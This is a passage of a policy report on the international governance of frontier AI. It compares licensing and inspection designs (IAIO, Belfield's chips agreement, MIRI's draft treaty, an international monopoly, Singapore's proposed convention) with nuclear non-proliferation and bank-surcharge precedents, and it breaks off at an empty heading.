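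A hierarchy also has a drawback, because states that dislike the leading institution's decisions have no alternative to turn to and may eventually create a competitor. Regime complexes without a leader may become more stable over time as institutions specialize or one becomes dominant. Elsig, Kim and colleagues argue that regime complexes become more hierarchical as the links between institutions intensify.

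Overlap between institutions does less harm when a strict one offers something that a lenient one can't, as Pratt (2019) argues with evidence from development finance and election monitoring. Governments value a strict monitor's approval more, which gives them a reason to meet the higher standard. But governments that hold flawed elections can invite lenient monitors to contradict the strict ones. In a survey experiment in Turkey, people who saw conflicting verdicts thought better of an election than people who saw only criticism. An AI developer could likewise publish a friendly auditor's report next to a critical one from a government institute.

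### Which bodies could lead on AI?

AI institutions overlap and have no agreed leader. Under the framework, this combination should work worst. Agreeing on a lead institution for each task would be easier than agreeing on one for all of AI governance.

| Task | Most plausible lead | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
| Technical standards | International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with its electrical counterpart, the IEC | European standards bodies, which write standards for the AI Act |
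| Testing of models | Network of national AI safety institutes | European Commission's AI Office |
| Verification between states | None yet | National agencies that hold export and chip records |

The Carnegie Endowment expected a permanent body for scientific assessment to grow out of the AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a British summit in 2023, but the UN created a separate panel instead. Two reports can serve as a check on each other, but they also let a government quote whichever it prefers. The UN panel could defer to the Safety Report on dangerous capabilities and concentrate on economic and social effects. It reports yearly, while the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to produce its reports. Whichever body leads will need standing arrangements with developers to learn about their newest models.

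Technical standards are the easiest area in which to defer to an existing body. ISO has about 170 national members, including American and Chinese ones, and WTO rules already encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. But ISO's committees are better suited to describing how to run a test than to deciding how much risk is acceptable. Governments disagree about acceptable risk and are unlikely to let a standards body decide it.

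The safety institutes have the technical staff to test models, and several already test them before release. But China is outside their network, and no government has to accept another institute's results. The European Commission can also insist on its own evaluation, so a developer might go through similar tests twice.

The case for a single body is strongest for verification. Governments that distrust each other need one set of findings, because if two inspectorates reached different conclusions, each side would believe the one that suited it. The IAEA and the OPCW have experienced inspectors but no mandate to inspect AI.

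### A company with conflicting orders

Anthropic came close to a serious conflict between regulators in June 2026, when it needed a US licence to supply Fable 5 to foreigners. The United States lifted that requirement about a month before the European Commission could start enforcing its power to demand access to models. If the requirement had still been in force then, letting European officials test the model might have broken American law, and refusing might have led to a large EU fine.

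A company in that position would probably obey its home government, which can prosecute its managers, and ask it for a licence to admit the Europeans. If the government refused, the company could pay the fine or leave the EU market. The choice is easier when two sets of rules differ only in strictness, because the company can follow the stricter rules everywhere or, if it is cheaper, offer different versions of its model in different markets.

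An AI developer may also benefit from confusion among several regulators. Pratt compares states in a regime complex to multinational firms, which exploit differences between national rules to avoid the most expensive ones. A developer could seek approval from the most lenient regulator and present that approval to the others as proof of safety. Or it could argue that it has not broken any global standard because no clear one exists.

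The usual remedy for conflicting rules is to make them identical, which is often impossible. Under another approach, which lawyers call conflict of laws, the rules stay different but the authorities agree how far each one's power extends and what happens when their powers overlap. For AI, the US government could license developers in advance to give a list of trusted foreign evaluators access to their models. The Commission could accept some tests by the American institute instead of repeating them. Neither step would require a central body, but the two sides would have to agree before an emergency, when there may be little time to negotiate. Anthropic had only hours to comply with the June order.

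## Who should set the standards, issue the licences and inspect?

A licensing system for AI involves setting standards, issuing licences, inspecting, punishing breaches and hearing appeals. National governments could do all five jobs themselves or hand some to an international body. The main proposals for AI divide the work in very different ways, but they generally cover inspections more thoroughly than appeals.

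### Certifying the regulator

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators, then check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would license and supervise the companies. The design covers only civilian AI, so a model a government built for its armed forces would need no licence.

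One version of the standards would require each state to issue three kinds of licence:

- A model licence, for training and releasing any model that uses more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would tell the regulator in advance how it planned to train the model, with what data and on which hardware. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks, and the regulator would be able to check that the run took place on the hardware named.
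- A company licence, for firms that train models above a set amount of compute. A firm would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- A data-centre licence, for sites with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. The operator would account for every chip it bought, refuse to serve unlicensed companies or projects, and report customers who train frontier models.

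The example figures for models and data centres fit together. If a chip performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, as in the earlier calculation, 1,000 chips need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer avoiding licensed data centres would have to use a smaller site for longer or link several small ones. But 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the licence would cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. Trager and colleagues suggested the figure in 2023 and expected regulators to adjust it as algorithms improved.

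A small country with nobody able to judge a developer's tests could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, although it would still have to impose any penalties itself. Trager and colleagues expect this to cost less than a national agency and to reassure other states. They cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift company's and said that people would trust a lift less if a sign showed that the building's owner had inspected it. The same concern applies to the rest of the design, because states with frontier developers would normally inspect those developers themselves.

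It's unclear who would run the IAIO. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, so Trager and colleagues hesitate to make it a UN agency. It could be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names and is often criticised for lacking legitimate oversight. The founders could reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would give the states with the most to lose from a bad assessment a role in running the body that assesses them.

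### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also begins with national regulators and would make their rules stricter in stages. At first a developer would only have to notify the regulator before a frontier training run. Later, like the builders of nuclear power plants, it might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually it might need approval both to start training and to release the model.

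Regulators would also audit data centres. In one technique Belfield describes, the auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which should make the method easier for companies to accept.

An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. Governments would agree on safeguards at their AI summits, and the agency would begin to check compliance and later try out its own audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also have to promote research and share the benefits of AI.

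A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to cooperate, because only those with a certified system of regulation could import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would check chips at random to confirm that they were where the registry listed them. Belfield thinks this could work because the supply chain is concentrated. Only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear exporters control.

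The Secure Chips Agreement would give most of the power to the governments of the countries that make the chips and the machines for producing them. It would have less effect on China, which is building its own chip industry. It also assumes, as Belfield says, that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. If developers found much more efficient algorithms, or learned to train across many small sites, a state could build these models without the imports.

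*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar exchange, led by the United States and its democratic allies. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits with other countries. They would also use tools such as chip export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting their rules. National regulators would still deal with the companies.

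A club of allies can start sooner than a global organisation. Trager and colleagues point out that its members would also share sensitive information more readily. Members would be more willing to trust each other's judgement when a government could not explain its reasons. But other states would have less reason to regard the club's standards as legitimate, especially if they needed its approval to buy chips.

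### An agency that reviews training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, argues that artificial superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. Its researchers sketch a way to prevent this in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer the draft as an illustration for diplomats and lawyers to improve, and call its numbers guesses.

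The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) and limit training by the amount of compute.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the run to the ISIA before it starts |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the ISIA's Executive Council votes for an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possibility of an exception |

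When MIRI's researchers wrote the draft, companies had already trained some models with more computation than the ban would allow. The researchers estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit. They set the limit low to allow for improvements in algorithms.

The commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP as needing a report but not approval, though the treaty's text comes much closer to a licensing system. The government must hand over all the training code and give ISIA staff supervised access to the data, and the agency can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. If the ISIA doesn't reply within 30 days, the run counts as approved, but the agency can extend this period as often as it likes. It can also order a pause during training if the model shows worrying abilities.

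The ISIA would supervise the hardware too. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the agency. The current American rule on remote access starts at roughly 750 H100s. MIRI's researchers calculate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily use undeclared chips for a banned run. Inspectors could stay permanently at declared sites. If they could not reliably tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

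Governments would still punish people and organisations for research that the ISIA had restricted, including work on more efficient training methods, and each would need a domestic agency with the power to do so. The ISIA's Executive Council could make a state accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and could call for sanctions.

The Executive Council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none would have a veto. Ten members would make a quorum, and a simple majority of those voting could change a training threshold, so six votes might be enough. This would stop any one state from blocking the agency's work, but the United States and China could both lose a vote about their own developers, so it is hard to imagine either of them ratifying the text. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that governments may not trust an international organisation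 with so much authority. They suggest that the organisation could decide only the limits on AI development while governments made their own arrangements for checking compliance, or that the United States and China could begin with a bilateral treaty.

### One project instead of many licences

Governments could instead allow only one international project to develop the most advanced AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call this an International Monopoly. They note that many scholars and policymakers preferred the same solution for nuclear technology in the 1940s.

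The American government proposed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities in June 1946, in a plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would have owned or managed every such activity, from uranium mining onwards, and licensed the harmless ones. Inspectors would have had a relatively simple task, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would have been illegal, whatever its stated purpose. Similarly, inspectors enforcing an AI monopoly would look for large unauthorised training clusters without needing to study each developer's code. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect monitoring to be less invasive under a monopoly, though states might lose some sovereignty.

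The Baruch Plan failed because neither superpower would take the first risk. The United States wanted international control in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto over punishments. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

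A monopoly would also have to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that the two tasks conflicted. If the managers of an international AI project found a dangerous flaw in a model after spending years and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars building the model, they would need an outside body with the power to stop them.

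Belfield discusses a narrower version, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects in those countries. It would seek agreements with adversaries only after that, and in the meantime they would have strong reason to see it as a threat and build their own.

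Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly is more feasible than agreements to stop the technology from spreading or to limit its development. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. This lack of precedent is a serious objection to all three approaches if governments come to depend on AI for defence.

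### Singapore's proposed convention

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* compares it to the UN's climate convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions. Governments usually add detailed duties to such treaties later. For example, they adopted a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which limits particular chemicals, in 1987.

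Balakrishnan also said that the world might need a new institution for AI. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he gave two existing bodies as examples, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He did not ask for a halt to development, which he thinks is no longer possible because of rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He suggested that governments start by making their safety tests comparable and quickly reporting serious incidents to one another, which they could do even while they disagreed about how to govern AI.

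In July 2026 the ITU started a group on identity and trust for AI agents, with the support of 54 governments. Its technical specifications could settle how an agent proves who it is acting for and what records it must leave. As Biometric Update points out, governments would still have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what happens after a breach.

Singapore has left those questions open. A convention would have to settle whether one country must accept another's evaluation of a model, and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. The Assembly plans an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, but that meeting will not start treaty negotiations.

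The table compares the six designs. Where a national regulator issues the licences, it assumes that a company would appeal to that country's courts.

| Design | Sets standards | Issues licences | Inspects | Punishes | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | IAIO, with national regulators | National regulators | National regulators; the IAIO checks the regulators, and companies on request | States | National courts |
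| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The agency and AI summits | National regulators | National regulators, and later the agency | States, partly by withholding chips | National courts |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Member states together | National regulators | National regulators | Member states | National courts |
| MIRI's draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | ISIA | ISIA, in effect | ISIA | States; the ISIA can call for sanctions | ISIA's Executive Council, for states only |
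| International Monopoly (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | The monopoly | The monopoly, for less dangerous work | The monopoly | Not settled | Not settled |
| Singapore's convention (CNA) | Possibly a body like the ITU | Not settled | Possibly a body like the IAEA | Not settled | Not settled |

### The same training run under two designs

In the earlier example, a developer in state A trains its model in a data centre in state B, on machines from a provider based in state C. It plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has promised to test the model several times during training for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. State A could license this run under the IAIO, but MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit it because it is 300 times the limit. To compare the institutions rather than the thresholds, we assume that the model is for medical research and that the ISIA's Executive Council has voted to make an exception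 for such models.

Under the IAIO, the developer applies to A's regulator, and nobody at the international organisation reads the application. The data centre has a licence from B, so its operator must check the developer's licence before the run begins. If the developer then skips its second test, A's regulator can suspend the licence, and the developer can challenge the suspension in A's courts.

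If A's regulator ignores the missing test, B might never find out from the operator's usage records. If B became suspicious, it could complain to the IAIO, which might eventually withdraw A's certificate. Withdrawal would harm every AI company in A, including those that had done all their tests, and would probably come too late to affect the model that missed the test.

Under the draft treaty, A's government sends the training code to the ISIA, whose inspectors are already at the data centre in B. They can ask for copies of the partly trained model to run the missing test themselves. If the result worries them, the ISIA can order a pause and its inspectors can see whether the machines stop, so A's regulator has no opportunity to ignore the problem.

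But the ISIA's staff could also misread the test, and the developer has no right to take the agency to court if they do. A's government could raise the matter with the Executive Council, but it might not think one company worth a diplomatic dispute, and most members might be happy to see the developer delayed. An error in the ISIA's testing methods could also affect developers in every member state, while an error by A's regulator affects only the companies in A.

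### Secrets, speed and money

An inspector who understands a frontier model well enough to judge its safety may also learn how to build one. This is the main reason Trager and colleagues leave inspections of the leading developers to the developers' own governments. They cite evidence that some states used the IAEA to obtain nuclear know-how. The ISIA would log all access to data and protect the data against copying, but a hostile government would still have a strong reason to recruit an ISIA employee. The ISIA's ban would reduce the problem somewhat, since the training runs it normally permits would be well behind the frontier.

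Setting a standard can also reveal secrets. Suppose a developer in A finds a method that cuts the compute needed for training to a tenth. A's regulator now knows that an international threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should fall to 10²⁴, but if it explains why, rival developers will learn that such a method exists. If it proposes the lower figure without giving a reason, other governments will have to decide whether A is being responsible or trying to burden their companies. Trager and colleagues suggest that A could brief the organisation's head and a few staff in private, as governments do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. They think this would help in some cases but not all.

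International licensing could be quick once an agency existed, if its members had delegated enough power to it. The ISIA's director-general could change a training threshold immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. Agreeing to create such an agency would probably take much longer than any of its decisions. Even an agency with a light design is hard to set up. In 2023 Trager and colleagues recommended that governments agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held the first AI safety summit that November, and three years later no such organisation exists.

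An international agency can also come under political pressure through its budget. The ISIA's members would pay according to a scale derived from the UN's, on which the United States and China together contribute about 42 per cent. Either government could therefore cripple the inspectorate by withholding its contribution, without openly breaking the rules on inspections. A limit on each state's share could make the agency less dependent on them.

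### How independent are the regulators in China and the United States?

Certifying a national regulator is useful only if the regulator can refuse a company that its own government wants to help. Sceptics often doubt that a Chinese regulator could do this. The Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services, is the same organisation as the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The party also supervises the courts, and in 2017 Zhou Qiang, the president of China's highest court, told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence.

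The Cyberspace Administration is under political control, but it can still be strict with companies. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York, the regulator opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and the company accepted the penalty the same day. The greater concern is that the regulator could hardly refuse if party leaders wanted a favoured developer to finish a model quickly. A competitor would have little hope of persuading a court to intervene.

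The American officials with the most power over frontier developers are not independent either. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, whose department controls export licences, at any time. In June 2026 the department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic without publishing criteria for granting a licence. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences, though the payments would not reduce any risk the chips posed to national security.

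Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it generally can't ask a judge to overturn a decision just because it was unreasonable. That is the argument a developer with a well-tested model would most want to make.

A new American regulator might have more legal protection, but that may not be enough to keep it independent. Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with five members on fixed terms, whom the president may remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving any of these reasons. An AI commission with the same protections could face the same pressure if it delayed a model that the White House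 wanted released.

The two countries still differ in how much an outsider can learn. Anthropic publicly disputed the government's evidence in June, one of its customers sued, and journalists obtained the commerce secretary's letter. American judges have life tenure and regularly rule against the president. An international assessor would therefore have a good chance of discovering political interference in the United States, even if nobody there had prevented it. In China the assessor would depend much more on what the authorities chose to disclose.

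Nuclear safety provides some evidence on how well foreign experts judge a regulator's independence. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which China and the United States have joined, requires governments to keep the regulation of nuclear power effectively separate from its promotion. In 2007 an IAEA team reviewed Japan's regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted the industry, and concluded that it was effectively independent. Four years later a tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and Japan replaced the agency in 2012.

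The IAIO's assessors would need to check how a regulator works in practice, as well as reading its statutes and organisation chart. They could ask who can dismiss its head, who pays its staff, and whether it has ever refused a licence to an important company. They could also repeat the safety tests on a few licensed models chosen at random. Repeating the tests would be the most convincing check, but it would give foreign experts access to the models, and governments choose national licensing to avoid that.

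## Can rules bind some states and firms and leave others out?

Most rules on AI already treat some actors differently from others. An agreement can do this in four ways:

- It can divide states into classes with different duties, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does.
- It can name the firms that must do more, as financial regulators do with the world's most important banks.
- It can apply only above a certain size, as the EU's rules for models with systemic risk do.
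- It can exempt some activities, usually those of armed forces and other state bodies.

The heavier duties can fall on either the stronger or the weaker parties. The largest banks must hold more capital than small ones, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places its heaviest duties on states without nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear and non-nuclear states

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. *The Nuclear Club*, a history by Jonathan Hunt, describes them as "legacy members" of a club that closed to new entrants on that date. The treaty text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, gives these states and the treaty's other parties different duties.

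| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | May keep them for now, but may not hand them over or help others build them | May not build or acquire them |
| **Inspection** | No duty under the treaty | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material |
| **Peaceful use** | Must help others to benefit, if in a position to do so | Have a right to nuclear energy and to exchange equipment and knowledge |
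| **Disarmament** | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | The same duty |

The nuclear powers also promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, without charging for the research behind them. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours, but nobody does so today, so the promise turned out to be worthless.

The UN General Assembly backed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1969 reprint). The IAEA's list of votes shows that Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. France, India, Brazil and Argentina were among the states that abstained.

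### Why most states accepted the lesser status

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, uses a simple model to explain who joined. A state will give up nuclear weapons if

*a* + *c* + *d* ≥ *z*

Here *a* is what the state receives for joining, *c* is what it saves by not building weapons, and *d* is the penalty for staying out. The last term, *z*, is what it would lose if a rival had the bomb and it did not.

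Suppose the treaty offers every state a reward of 1, weapons cost 2 and the penalty for staying out is 1. A state that would lose 3 by joining still joins, because the reward, the savings on weapons and the avoided penalty add up to 4. A state that would lose 6 joins only if a superpower adds something worth at least 2, such as a promise of protection. A state that would lose 20 needs an extra 16, and the superpowers may prefer to leave it out and penalise it rather than provide that much.

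Verdier finds all three groups in the treaty's history. Mexico, Peru and Senegal ratified quickly, since they had no plans for a bomb and wanted American fuel for research reactors. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it tried to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa waited for decades. Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

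The model treats the superpowers as a single actor, which is a strong assumption about Cold War rivals. Coe and Vaynman (2015) justify it by arguing that the spread of weapons had disrupted both superpowers' alliances, so the two colluded to coerce reluctant states. They could do this only because most states complied voluntarily.

Many states without a frontier developer would probably accept an AI treaty that gave them chips and access to models. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their nuclear weapons, while an AI treaty that restrained frontier developers would restrict the United States and China most. Those are also the two governments best able to enforce it.

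### The disarmament complaint

The parties review the NPT about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said afterwards that "a third failure to reach a consensus outcome is disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

Observers disagree about the cause. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the parties deadlocked in 2015, 2022 and 2026, each time over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran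 Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* likewise criticises their "intransigence".

The drafts support both accounts. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first draft with the fourth and last. By the last draft, negotiators had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals and a successor to New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February. They had also dropped the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely doesn't entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The United States was ready to accept this text, but the dispute over Iran prevented agreement. Iran was therefore the immediate obstacle, but even an agreed text would have contained little on disarmament.

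The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total peaked at about 70,000 in the 1980s, so the promise to disarm has been partly kept. But some arsenals are growing again, and no treaty now limits the two largest.

Non-nuclear states have also lost some of their bargaining power. The NPT ran for 25 years, after which a majority of parties could decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so non-nuclear states can no longer make another extension conditional on disarmament.

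Only North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the treaty's unequal bargain has been durable. But states have shown their resentment in other ways. Brazil has refused to accept the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. In 2017 more than 120 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. After the NPT's 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

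### The list of globally important banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital, so that shareholders rather than taxpayers would absorb losses. Every November since 2011, the Financial Stability Board has published a list of these banks. The November 2025 list had 29 banks, including eight American and five Chinese.

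The Basel Committee's method compares each bank with a sample of the world's largest:

indicator score = bank's amount ÷ total for the sample × 10,000

A bank with 2 per cent of the sample's total assets therefore scores 200 for size. The other four categories are its links with other financial firms, its complexity, its cross-border activity, and its role in services that would be hard to replace, such as payments. Each category counts for a fifth of the overall score. Supervisors can adjust the result if they think the figures leave something out.

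| Final score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0 per cent |
| 230–329 | 1.5 per cent |
| 330–429 | 2.0 per cent |
| 430–529 | 2.5 per cent |
| 530–629 | 3.5 per cent |

Regulators keep the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further, and would add a higher one if any bank entered it.

Neither the Committee nor the Board can impose the surcharge, so national regulators impose it and may set it higher. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase was in the 2.5 per cent bucket on the international list, but American rules required a surcharge of 4.5 per cent. A frontier AI list could work the same way, with an international minimum and stricter national rules. It would also depend on each government to bind its own companies.

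### Smaller at the end of the year

Because most of the scoring uses year-end figures, a bank can lower its surcharge by shrinking briefly in December. A bank with category scores of 250, 220, 180, 300 and 225 has an average of 235, which puts it in the 1.5 per cent bucket. If it cuts its derivatives until its complexity score falls from 300 to 270, its average drops to 229 and its surcharge to 1 per cent. On risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, that reduces the capital it must hold by €2.5 billion.

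*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that systemically important banks in Europe reduced a range of activities at year-end, and did so more when they had more to gain or could adjust their balance sheets more easily. In the United States, *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) found that banks mainly cut derivatives in the last quarter. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed measuring banks by their averages over the year, which would make a brief reduction much less useful.

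A developer near a compute threshold has a similar incentive. If duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, it might stop a planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and compensate by giving the finished model longer to work on each problem. The developer can't undo compute it has already used, as a bank can reverse a trade in January. But it has more to gain from staying below the threshold, because crossing it may mean needing a licence, outside tests and inspections, while a bank that moves up one bucket needs half a percentage point more capital.

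Several smaller steps would weaken this incentive. A developer might have to notify its regulator at 10²⁵, accept outside tests at 3 × 10²⁵ and obtain a licence at 10²⁶. A yearly limit for the whole company, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would also cover work divided among several models.

Another option, modelled on the banks' relative scores, is to rank developers by their share of the computing power that all large developers use. This test would keep up with technical progress without a vote on a new threshold. A serious weakness is that no developer's score would rise if every developer's models became more dangerous at the same rate.

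### Leaving out military AI

Exemptions for armed forces are common. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence systems out of their proposed organisation.

They give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, companies build most of the leading models and invest far more than governments. In the United States in 2022, companies invested about $47 billion and the federal government about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules, so an agreement seemed feasible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so waiting for it would delay everything else.

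Trager and colleagues also expect civilian rules to influence the military. Armed forces buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers, and civilian safety standards could become the benchmark for military systems. Regulators could test monitoring techniques on companies before governments consider them for military sites.

The exemption still leaves some of the most dangerous uses outside the rules. Trager and colleagues accept that competition between armed forces can be much fiercer than competition between firms, and that states behind the frontier may have the strongest reason to cut corners. They recall that the first nuclear test went ahead even though scientists on the Manhattan Project thought there was a small risk that it would ignite the atmosphere.

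An exemption also makes civilian rules harder to check. Suppose a provider shows inspectors 100,000 chips but says that 40,000 are doing classified work. The inspectors can confirm that those 40,000 chips exist but can't see what they compute. At the speed assumed earlier, 40,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days. A government could therefore let a favoured company train a commercial model under a military contract and release it later.

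Nuclear safeguards have a comparable gap. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from ordinary inspection to fuel a submarine, if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA. No state has yet done so, but Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and the United Kingdom.

Governments could narrow the gap without inspecting weapons. They could apply the full civilian rules to any model that leaves military control, whoever paid for its training, and report how many chips they had set aside for military work. They could also accept a more general duty like the one in the Chicago Convention, which excludes military aircraft but requires states to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate their military aircraft. An equivalent for AI might require armed forces to ensure that a cyber model can't spread beyond its target.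 Other states would struggle to verify compliance, but they would have a legal basis for complaint after an accident.

### Are unequal duties fair if they track risk?

Stricter rules are easy to justify for companies that can do more damage. Under the banking list, for example, a bank's surcharge rises with the harm its failure could cause.

The NPT fits the principle badly. The five states with recognised arsenals can do the most damage, but the treaty doesn't require them to accept inspection. Its defenders can reply that each additional nuclear state makes war or accident more likely, and that no treaty in 1968 could have disarmed the superpowers. This is a good argument for accepting the inequality temporarily but a poor one for making it permanent, which is why the promise to negotiate disarmament matters so much.

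The same test distinguishes AI proposals that look alike. A rule that puts the strictest duties on frontier developers resembles the bank surcharge, while a rule that lets existing frontier states continue but bars all others from catching up resembles the NPT and would need a similar promise in return.

Fairness also depends on who chooses the measure of risk. Training compute is an imperfect measure, and a state with few advanced chips could reasonably object if only the leading states set the threshold. That state might worry more about job losses or surveillance than about the cyberattacks the threshold is meant to prevent.

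### Do they protect the leaders?

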